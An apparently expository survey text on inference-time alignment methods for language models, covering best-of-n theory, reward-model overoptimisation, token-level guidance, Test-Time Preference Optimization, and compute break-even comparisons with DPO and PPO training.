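Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

π_n(y | x) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show. The first term is the chance that no draw beats y, and the second is the chance that every draw falls short of it.

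In the earlier example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their scores are 0, 1 and 2. Four draws contain no C with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41, so best-of-4 returns C 59% of the time:

| Policy | A | B | C | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.53 | 0.56 |
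| Exact RLHF solution, β = 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 1.55 | 0.56 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 1.47 |

Best-of-4 gets almost as much reward as the exact RLHF solution at the same KL divergence. Unlike RLHF, it uses only the order of the scores, so it would behave the same way if C scored 100 instead of 2.

Two simple bounds describe how far best-of-n moves from the reference model and how much it gains:

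KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

Win rate against the reference model ≤ n/(n + 1)

The second holds because, if we draw one more response from the reference model, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to score highest, so the extra one beats all n candidates with probability 1/(n + 1). For the first, let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response. For the highest-scoring of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies that response's probability. Averaging the log of this factor gives the bound.

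With n = 4, the KL divergence is at most 0.64 nats (units of the natural logarithm) and the win rate at most 80%. With n = 16, the limits are 1.84 nats and 94%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few samples. The win rate is calculated from the reward model's scores, so people may prefer the chosen responses less often.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula, which many earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples we draw. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice, which is normal for long responses but not for one-word answers.

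Best-of-n always picks the highest-scoring candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) instead picks each candidate with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). If four candidates score 0, 1, 2 and 2 and λ = 1, their chances are 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%. As n grows, the output distribution converges to the exact RLHF solution with β = λ, at a rate of 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.1 from that solution with 14 samples if λ = 0.5, or about 55,000 if λ = 0.1.

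### The dispute over imperfect reward models

With more candidates, best-of-n is more likely to find an excellent response, but it can also overoptimise the reward model. Researchers disagree about whether it is still the best way to use a flawed reward model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that it is not. They measure how much average true reward a method loses compared with a good target policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-n loses at most

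C/n + ε√n

Here ε is the reward model's typical error on the reference model's responses, and C measures how rarely the reference model produces what the target policy would. If the target policy answers the way the reference model does in its best 5% of responses, C is 20. The first term falls as n grows and the second rises, so there is a best n, and increasing n beyond it does harm.

Even with the best n, the worst-case loss of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3), where ε is the size of the reward model's errors, while the best possible method's loss shrinks as ε. Making those errors a thousand times smaller would reduce best-of-n's worst-case loss only a hundredfold.

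An alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each candidate a weight proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and zero weight below it. Suppose the threshold is 0 and two candidates score 2 and 4. The second gets twice the weight of the first, compared with 7.4 times under the exponential rule with λ = 1. A single mistaken high score therefore does less damage. For a fixed strength of this restraint, the guarantee holds however many samples the method draws.

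Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school maths problems (GSM8K) with the small model Phi-3-Mini and four reward models. These are the changes in accuracy relative to the model alone:

| Reward model | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1% | +12.4% |

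Restraint helped with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the better ones. The comparison also favours the new method, because the researchers tuned its strength but kept n fixed at 8,192 for best-of-n. Many of the differences in their tests were not statistically significant.

A year later, Block took a more favourable view of best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate instead of average reward, because developers learn rewards from comparisons, so the size of the true reward may have no clear meaning. Multiplying every score by ten changes a reward model's squared error but not which candidate best-of-n picks, so they measure the reward model's error by how often it misjudges pairs of the reference model's responses.

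Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is provably optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier negative result relied on rare responses with very high true reward. Missing such a response can greatly lower the average reward, but it can reduce the number of wins by at most one per comparison.

Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n still leads to overoptimisation. They propose drawing N samples and returning a random one from the N/M with the highest scores, for a fixed M. With M = 16, a developer who draws 160 samples picks at random from the best 10. Drawing more samples then estimates the top sixteenth more accurately without selecting for more extreme scores. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can have a much lower win rate than this rule.

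Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) take a middle position in *Best-of-Tails*, arguing that the right rule depends on the prompt. In their model, scores run from 0 to 1. When few responses score close to 1, it is better to take the top scorer, because a cautious rule would waste most of the search. When many do, taking the top scorer adds little reward and exposes the choice to the reward model's errors. Their method estimates the shape of the distribution from the candidates' scores and adjusts its caution for each prompt. They report better results than fixed rules on maths, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

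Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of performance measure. For a chatbot whose developers care about how often users prefer its response, Sriraman and Block's assumptions seem closer to practice, and a moderate n is a sensible default. Average reward matters more when a few responses are far more valuable than the rest. None of these results establishes how many preference labels developers need to get a sufficiently accurate reward model. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) notes this gap in the earlier theory and studies which rewards a system can learn from preference data alone.

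### Steering one token at a time

Best-of-n has to wait for complete responses before it can choose. Token-level guidance steps in at every token. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the general rule:

new probability of token t ∝ π_ref(t | text so far) × exp(w × score of the text including t)

The rule adds w times the score to each token's logit, so the weight w sets the strength of the guidance. In the toy vocabulary, the logits are 2, 1 and 0. If the scores after adding each token are, for example, 0, 1 and 0.5, then with w = 1 the logits become 2, 2 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 45%, 45% and 10%.

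Scoring an unfinished response is difficult because a normal reward model's scores are reliable only for complete ones. ARGS uses a normal reward model anyway. PARGS trains a reward model on fragments, but the training treats every fragment of a preferred response as better than the matching fragment of the rejected one, even though a good response may begin badly. CD-Q trains a value model, much like the one in PPO, to predict the finished response's reward. It did best of the three in Chittepu and colleagues' tests.

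Even a perfect prediction of the average reward would not reproduce the exact RLHF solution. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but with β = 1, the exact solution multiplies the first token's probability by e, or 2.72, and the second's by the average of 1 and e², or 4.19, before normalising. Computing these factors exactly would require averaging exp(r/β) over every possible continuation, which is impractical.

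Guidance can also come from a pair of small models, one from before preference training and one from after it. As in DPO, the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities serves as an implicit reward, which we can apply to a larger model:

new probability of t ∝ π_large(t) × π_small, trained(t) / π_small, untrained(t)

Suppose the large model gives a polite word a probability of 20%, a blunt one 60%, and all other words 20% combined. Training raised the small model's probability for the polite word from 10% to 30%, lowered it for the blunt word from 60% to 40%, and left the others at 30%. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the resulting ratios of 3, 0.67 and 1, then normalising, gives 50%, 33% and 17%. The two models need the same vocabulary, and anything the small model learned wrongly carries over to the large model's output.

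*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies this idea to flow models, a kind of image generator, using public pairs of models from before and after reward training. The method is meant to make reward training reusable, because ordinary training ties a reward to one model and developers must repeat the run for each new version. Success with images does not show that the method works as well for text, where small errors in many tokens can add up.

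### Test-Time Preference Optimization

Test-Time Preference Optimization (TPO) changes the text that the model reads before it answers. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, introduced it in January 2025. It works as follows:

1. Sample five responses to the prompt and score them with a reward model.
2. Show the model the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and ask it to explain why one is better than the other.
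3. Ask the model to turn this criticism into instructions for improvement.
4. Sample five new responses that follow the instructions, score them and add them to the pool.
5. Repeat from step 2, then return the highest-scoring response in the pool.

In one example, a user asks how to get water in the desert. According to the criticism, one response is better because it describes several methods, and the other is worse because it is too simple. The instructions are then to add more examples and the limits of each method.

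Li and colleagues call the criticism a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient". The analogy is loose, because following the instructions isn't guaranteed to improve the score. But contrasting a good response with a bad one helps here too. When the model revised its best response without seeing a rejected one, the scores improved less from the second round onwards.

They tested TPO on Llama-3.1-70B-SFT, which had no preference training. For comparison, they trained the same model with DPO, using the same reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses to each training prompt. They also included Meta's own preference-trained version, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

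| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 61.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 50.4 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 63.4 |
| Instruct | 59.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT with TPO, two rounds | 69.7 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 71.2 |
| Instruct with TPO, two rounds | 69.5 | 48.5 | 39.1 | 71.6 |

On Arena-Hard, two rounds of TPO raised the SFT model's score from 44.1 to about 70, well above both trained models. With a different reward model, the score was almost the same, at 70.5.

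The AlpacaEval results are less impressive. TPO more than doubled the raw win rate, but after correction for length it was barely ahead of DPO and behind Instruct. Much of the raw gain therefore probably came from longer responses, and the same may be true of Arena-Hard, where the researchers reported no length-corrected figures. The DPO model is also not the strongest possible competitor, because it learned from a fixed set of pairs. In tests by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO with fresh samples did much better than DPO with fixed pairs on the same two chat benchmarks.

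On two other benchmarks, HH-RLHF for general preferences and BeaverTails for safety, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results. TPO returns whichever response that model scores highest, so a high score is weak evidence of quality. As a partial check, the researchers used a second reward model to guide the search and the original one to score the results. The HH-RLHF score still rose from −4.1 to 0.1, slightly more than when one model was used for both. The improvement therefore didn't come only from exploiting one model's mistakes, though two reward models can share the same biases.

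With 15 responses over two rounds, TPO also beat best-of-n, winning 65.2% of GPT-4's comparisons against best-of-30 and 57.5% against best-of-60, though it also had to generate the criticism and instructions. This is probably because best-of-60 can make a response at most 60 times as likely, while new instructions can change the probability of every token and so make a rare kind of response common.

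This works only if the model can follow the criticism. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score of new responses on HH-RLHF fell from round to round. TPO could still return one of the first five responses, so its final choice would score no lower than best-of-5. By contrast, a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 53.8 to 72.2 on Arena-Hard. Li and colleagues suggest that training small models for the task might help.

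Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) later got more mixed results in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, where they ran TPO on versions of the 70B models compressed to about 4 bits per weight. On the newer Arena-Hard 2, three rounds of TPO raised the SFT model's score only from 5.5 to 6.0, below DPO at 6.3 and Instruct at 6.8. On Math500, TPO reached 32.0, against 25.8 for DPO and 24.0 for Instruct. TPO's large lead on Arena-Hard therefore does not carry over to every setting, but these results do not refute the original ones, because compression may have damaged the models' ability to use criticism.

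Mo and colleagues' own method prompts the model to compare several of its best responses and combine their strengths. It scored 8.4 on Arena-Hard 2, ahead of both trained models, but only 28.2 on Math500. Merging several explanations may help more with open-ended answers than with calculations.

### Comparison with trained models on safety

Chittepu and colleagues compared several of these methods with trained models in July 2026, on prompts where helpfulness and safety can conflict. They used separate models for the reward r and for a cost c that measures harm, and scored each response by

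r − λc

A response with a reward of 3 and a cost of 4 scores higher than a harmless one with a reward of 2 when λ = 0, but lower when λ = 0.6. The researchers sampled responses to a small set of prompts and searched for the smallest λ that kept the average cost within a chosen limit. For Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.6.

Two separate 7-billion-parameter models then judged the helpfulness and harm of responses to 1,024 test prompts. Safe-RLHF, which trains the policy with PPO-style reinforcement learning under the same kind of cost limit, had the best balance of the two. Among the methods that don't change the weights, best-of-n with λ = 0.6 came closest. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO for the same problem, and about as harmless. The token-level methods were safer than the SFT model but less helpful.

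With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Safe-RLHF again came first and best-of-n scored about the same as SafeDPO. The judge's ratings hardly changed with λ, probably because it did not separate helpfulness from harmlessness well. Its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised judges.

This result fits the first DPO experiments, where DPO roughly matched best-of-128 on dialogue. Best-of-n can therefore compete with a simple trained model, but reinforcement learning with the same kind of feedback can do better. The 2026 comparison covers only 3-billion-parameter models and one type of task, so it is weak evidence about the large models companies now deploy.

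### What extra work on a query can and cannot do

The main advantage of these methods is that developers can change the preference immediately, without training a new policy. For example, they can use a reward model that favours short answers for one user and one that favours detail for another, or raise λ for a medical service. Hsu and colleagues add that many language models are available only through a company's interface, so developers cannot change their weights. Best-of-n needs only samples from such a model, while token-level guidance also needs its next-token probabilities.

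Because the weights don't change, the model also keeps all its other skills, but its undesirable behaviors return as soon as someone runs it without the search.

The main limit of search is that it can find only responses the model can already produce. If the model writes a good response 1% of the time, 16 samples have only a 15% chance of including one. If it writes one once in a million attempts, even 10,000 samples have only a 1% chance. RLHF faces the same obstacle at first, but its small gains build up over thousands of updates, while best-of-n starts again from the same model on every query. Training can therefore make a response many orders of magnitude more likely, while best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as likely.

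A reward model's errors make rare good responses even harder to find. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses loses true reward in proportion to ε√C, where ε is the reward model's error and C measures how rare good responses are. If good responses become a hundred times rarer, this loss grows tenfold, however much computing power the method uses. TPO can avoid this bound because its instructions change what the model samples. But TPO relies on the model being able to produce a good response when told what to improve, which the 8B model often could not do.

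Training and search can also work together. TPO raised the Arena-Hard score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which had already had preference training, from 59.0 to 69.5. Training can in turn help search by making good responses more common among the samples, and some researchers now fine-tune models specifically to improve their best-of-n results.

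## The costs of training and of extra work per query

Best-of-n and TPO skip preference training but do extra computation on every query. Preference training takes a lot of compute at the start, but afterwards each response takes the same compute as it did before training. Which approach uses less compute in total depends mainly on how many queries the model will answer.

### The training bill

Running a model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the gradient takes about four more. For a model with N weights and a DPO batch of B sequences of L tokens, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) gives a total of about 6NBL operations, plus a forward pass through the reference model. Including that pass, training takes about eight operations per weight for each token.

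PPO needs more computation than DPO. For each token, writing the response, scoring it, and running the reference and value models on it each take two operations per parameter. Updating the policy and the value model takes six each, for a total of 20. If PPO trains on each batch four times, only the updates are repeated, and the total rises to 56.

Memory follows a similar pattern. A frozen model needs two bytes per weight in a 16-bit format. A model in training usually needs about 16: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy and eight for Adam's two running averages. If every model has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

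| Method | Models in memory | Memory | Operations per weight and token |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, one update per batch | Policy, reference, reward, value | 252 GB | 20 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Policy, reference, reward | 140 GB | 12 |
| DPO | Policy, reference | 126 GB | 8 |
| DPO with LoRA | Policy with small added matrices | About 15 GB | 6 |

These totals leave out the intermediate results that each pass stores. GRPO removes the value model but needs many responses to each prompt. DPO also removes the reward model and the sampling, if the preference pairs already exist. LoRA removes the gradients and the optimizer's running averages for the frozen weights. It also needs no separate reference model, because switching off the added matrices turns the policy back into the reference model. Training still runs the whole network forwards and backwards, so LoRA saves much more memory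 than computation. In *M3PO* (2025), DPO with LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model took 10 GPU-hours and used at most 14 GB of memory, about the size of the weights alone.

Operation counts understate how long sampling takes. A model generates one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory for each one, whereas a training step processes all the tokens of a response together. Generation accounts for only two of GRPO's 12 operations, but it took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical step for an 8-billion-parameter model in the main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026). A few long responses can also delay a whole batch. Responses from the project's 30-billion-parameter model averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384.

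*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports training times for three methods, all with LoRA. Three passes through the data took about 11 hours for SFT and 32.6 hours for DPO on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO. Testing a model on the project's tasks took another 36 to 44 hours, longer than DPO training.

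### Preference training compared with pretraining

Preference training has usually been a small part of total training compute. For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT in 2022, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and PPO took 60, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so the two stages together added 1.8%.

The figures in *Olmo 3* allow a similar estimate for a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025. Pretraining took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 H100s, or roughly 1.04 million GPU-hours. Trying a full set of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. A single run therefore used at most 1,152 GPU-hours, or 0.1% of pretraining. An extended reinforcement learning run took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours (11% of pretraining), but this stage was aimed largely at reasoning and checkable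 answers.

Developers also use more compute than a single run requires, because they have to find good settings first. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports 2,809 H100-hours of DPO training on 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models across its experiments, and 614 more for evaluation.

One DPO run cost at most about $2,300 at the price of $2 per H100-hour used in *Olmo 3*. Human labels can cost more. For example, if a comparison takes three minutes and costs $1, 60,000 of them take 3,000 hours of work and cost $60,000. AI labels are much cheaper. A judge the same size as the policy can read both responses once with a quarter of the computation that DPO uses to train on the pair. A judge that writes out its reasoning uses more.

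Search does not avoid the cost of labels, because somebody has to supply the comparisons that train its reward model.

### Checking the published comparison with TPO

Li and colleagues estimate that training their 70-billion-parameter DPO model on 64,000 examples took about 72,840 PFLOPs, where one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations. TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query. Their paper describes this as less than 0.01% of the computation used for training, but the correct figure is 0.013%, which they give on their conference poster.

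The ratio compares a single query with a training run that benefits every later query. TPO has used as much computation as the training run after about 7,800 queries (72,840/9.3).

We can check the training figure. The dataset, UltraFeedback, has 63,967 prompts, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025). Li and colleagues give a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and about 69.5 billion of the model's weights take part in matrix multiplications. At eight operations per weight and token, the total is

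63,967 × 2,048 × 8 × 69.5 billion ≈ 72,840 PFLOPs

This matches the published figure, but DPO trains on two responses to each prompt, and the estimate seems to include only one. It may instead include both responses but only the forward passes through the policy and the reference model, which also gives eight operations. The counting tool that Li and colleagues used leaves out the backward pass by default, according to its page on PyPI, a repository of Python software. Under either explanation, the full count is 16 operations, so training takes twice the published amount of computation.

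The estimate also seems to leave out the compute used to make the pairs. Li and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the best and the worst, but they describe the 72,840 PFLOPs as training compute. Five responses at two operations each would add 91,050 PFLOPs.

The last correction is to the compute per query. The DPO model also has to answer, which takes 0.57 PFLOPs for a response of 4,096 tokens, the limit Li and colleagues assume for TPO. TPO therefore uses about 8.7 PFLOPs more per query than the DPO model.

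| Calculation | Training, PFLOPs | Extra per query, PFLOPs | Break-even, queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 72,840 | 9.3 | 7,800 |
| Both responses in each pair | 145,680 | 9.3 | 15,700 |
| Sampling the pairs as well | 236,730 | 9.3 | 25,500 |
| Less the cost of an ordinary response | 236,730 | 8.7 | 27,100 |

Each correction favours TPO, and trying four learning rates instead of one would raise the break-even point further, to about 77,000 queries. But DPO benefits if generation is slower than training. If each operation takes five times as long in generation, the break-even point measured in GPU time falls from 27,100 to about 13,800 queries, because nearly all of TPO's work is generation. Real texts are also shorter than the maximum lengths, which favours DPO if its training texts fall further below their limit than TPO's texts do.

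The answer is still roughly thousands or tens of thousands of queries. A service with a million queries a day would reach 27,100 in 39 minutes, while a researcher running a few hundred test prompts would not reach it. The calculation compares only costs, not quality. TPO scored far higher than this DPO model on Arena-Hard, so matching its quality by training might take a more expensive run.

### A general formula

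Let T be the one-off cost of training, c the cost of an ordinary response and k the number of times more that search costs. After M queries, the totals are

Training: T + cM

Search: kcM

They are equal when M = T/((k − 1)c).

For best-of-n, k is about n, and we can go a step further. Suppose developers make D training pairs by sampling five responses to each prompt, and all responses have the same length. Each pair then costs 16 operations per weight and token for DPO and 10 for sampling. Each extra candidate at query time costs two, so a training pair costs as much as 13 candidates, and the break-even point is

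M = 13D/(n − 1)

Model size cancels out of the formula, so it doesn't affect how many queries it takes before training uses less total compute than best-of-n sampling. With 64,000 preference pairs, that takes about 55,000 queries compared with best-of-16 and about 277,000 compared with best-of-4. The formula leaves out the compute for scoring responses, which adds little if the reward model is small.

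Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, measured the GPU time that training and best-of-16 take for an image generator. One image took 1.75 seconds on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds, or 16.4 times as long. The time saved by not running best-of-16 offsets 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning after about 134,000 prompts. The model in the study needed about 2,000 GPU-hours, so its break-even point is 267,000 prompts. A newer training method that needs about 90 hours on faster chips would lower it to about 36,000.

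In the same study, best-of-16 did about as well as one image from the trained model on most prompts. On prompts that specified how objects were arranged, such as one to the left of another, people judged the trained model's image correct 37 to 39 percentage points more often, so the trained model was the better choice for those prompts even before the break-even point. The reward came from an automatic check of objects, colours and positions, so the size of the gap may not carry over to human preferences about text.

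### Waiting time

Sampling n responses takes about n times as much computation as sampling one, but the user need not wait n times as long. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) explains that serving software can generate the responses in parallel, so best-of-2 doubles the computation but adds only a modest delay. Without enough parallel capacity, the delay grows with n. In *EcoAlign* (2025), which tested vision-language models, best-of-5 cost 5.6 times as much as a single response and took 5.2 times as long. The paper's own search method was much better on safety and usefulness, but it cost 31.9 times as much and took 16.4 times as long.

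Even when the samples run in parallel, best-of-n cannot choose a response until the slowest sample finishes, so it cannot show the user the response as it is generated. At 50 tokens per second, a user would wait 10 seconds to see the first word of a 500-token answer.

TPO has a longer minimum delay because each step depends on the one before it. In each round, the model writes a criticism, then instructions, then new responses. Generating the first set of responses and then running two rounds takes seven stages, which must run in sequence however many chips are available. If every stage takes as long as an ordinary response, the user waits seven times as long.

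Token-level guidance can be faster. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) use a small, safety-trained model to guide the first few tokens of a larger model's response. Generating one continuation took about twice as long and achieved roughly 80% of the gain in safety, while generating three and choosing the safest took about five times as long.

### When preferences change or differ between users

Training fits a model to the preferences in its data. If the developers later want different preferences, they have to pay for training again, so a run recovers its cost only if its preferences stay in use until the break-even point. Training also takes time. In *Olmo 3*, the DPO stage took several days because the computing cluster was unstable.

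Search avoids this retraining. With Chawla and colleagues' method, for example, developers can change at any time how strongly the safe model guides the other one. But if no existing reward model measures a preference, developers still need new labels and a new reward model, so search only saves them from retraining the policy.

The same calculation applies to each user who wants a personal model. With a dataset the size of UltraFeedback, someone who sends 20 queries a day would take 3.7 years to reach the break-even point of 27,100 queries. A personal dataset would be much smaller. With 500 pairs, the formula for best-of-16 gives a break-even point of about 430 queries, or three weeks of use, though getting one person to judge 500 pairs is harder than reaching that point.

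*T-POP* addresses this problem for new users, who have not yet supplied any preferences. It learns from comparisons the user makes while the model is generating text, and steers the output without fine-tuning the model.

LoRA makes it more practical to train a model for each user by reducing storage. Ten thousand full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 140 terabytes. If each user's added matrices are 0.5% of the size of the model, all ten thousand sets take up only 0.7 terabytes, plus one shared copy of the model. Each user's training run still needs its own forward and backward passes.

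### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can also do the search once, during training, and teach the model to produce similar results from a single sample. *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) describes one such method, BoNBoN, which fine-tunes a model to approximate the best-of-n distribution.

The simplest version of best-of-n distillation samples n responses to each training prompt and runs SFT on the one with the highest reward model score. The SFT loss is lowest when the student gives each response the same probability as best-of-n does. A perfect student of best-of-16 would therefore need only one sample per query to match its win rate against the original model, which is up to 94% by the reward model's scores. Taking the best of 16 samples from that student would be equivalent to taking the best of 256 from the original model.

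This version discards 15 of every 16 responses. A less wasteful one trains on all of them, weighting each by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the model's responses that it outscores. This weight is right because best-of-n multiplies the response's probability by the same factor. With n = 16, a response better than 90% of the others gets a weight of 3.3, and a median response gets 0.0005.

To train a model to imitate best-of-16, sampling 16 responses to each prompt takes 32 operations per weight and token, and SFT on the winner takes six, for a total of 38. Running best-of-16 on each query instead takes 30 more operations per weight and token than sampling one response. With 64,000 training prompts, imitation therefore uses less total compute after about 81,000 queries.

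DPO on the best and worst of several samples works in a similar way, and its results suggest how far training can replace search at query time. In the first DPO experiments, single responses from the trained model roughly matched best-of-128 on dialogue. For images, Bhatnagar found that a single image from the trained model was correct as often as people could find a correct one among about eight from the untrained model. These models learned from pairs or rewards instead of imitating the best samples, so the results are only indirect evidence for imitation.

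*HyperAlign* (Xie, Guo and Gong, 2026) keeps some of the flexibility of search by training a second network that generates a small LoRA update to an image generator for each prompt. One forward pass through this network replaces an optimisation that can take several minutes per image, and the researchers report better results than existing methods on two generators. Because the update depends on the prompt, the method doesn't have to find one set of weights that suits every request, but it still has to train the second network for a particular reward.

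Training a model to imitate the best responses may make later search less useful, because the model then produces less varied candidates. Ousherovitch and Tewari instead trained a model for use with many samples, by giving less weight to problems that it would probably solve at least once in 64 attempts. Compared with ordinary SFT, the share of competition maths problems solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 59.8% to 67.6%. The share solved in one attempt fell from 15.8% to 13.5%, but this difference is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance. Developers should therefore decide how many samples they will use per query before they train.

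### Choosing between them

Training suits a service with many queries and stable preferences, especially if users expect an immediate answer. It also suits models that run on people's own devices, where search would use the owner's battery and time on every query. Search is a better fit for a company that drafts a few hundred contracts a month, because the company would take years to reach the break-even point, its users can wait a minute for a better draft, and it may want to change its criteria for each client.

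Training saves computation after fewer queries when good responses are very rare. If the model writes a good response once in every thousand attempts, finding one with 90% probability takes about 2,300 samples. By the formula, training on 64,000 pairs then uses less total computation than repeated sampling after about 360 queries, if it makes good responses common. Sampling five responses to make each pair would rarely produce a good one, so the developers would probably need examples from a stronger model.

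A new service can begin with best-of-16 search and train later. Each query produces a high-scoring and a low-scoring response to a real user's prompt, and developers can save these pairs for DPO if users have agreed to this use of their data. Because the responses have already been sampled, the extra compute for each training pair falls from the equivalent of 13 candidates to eight.
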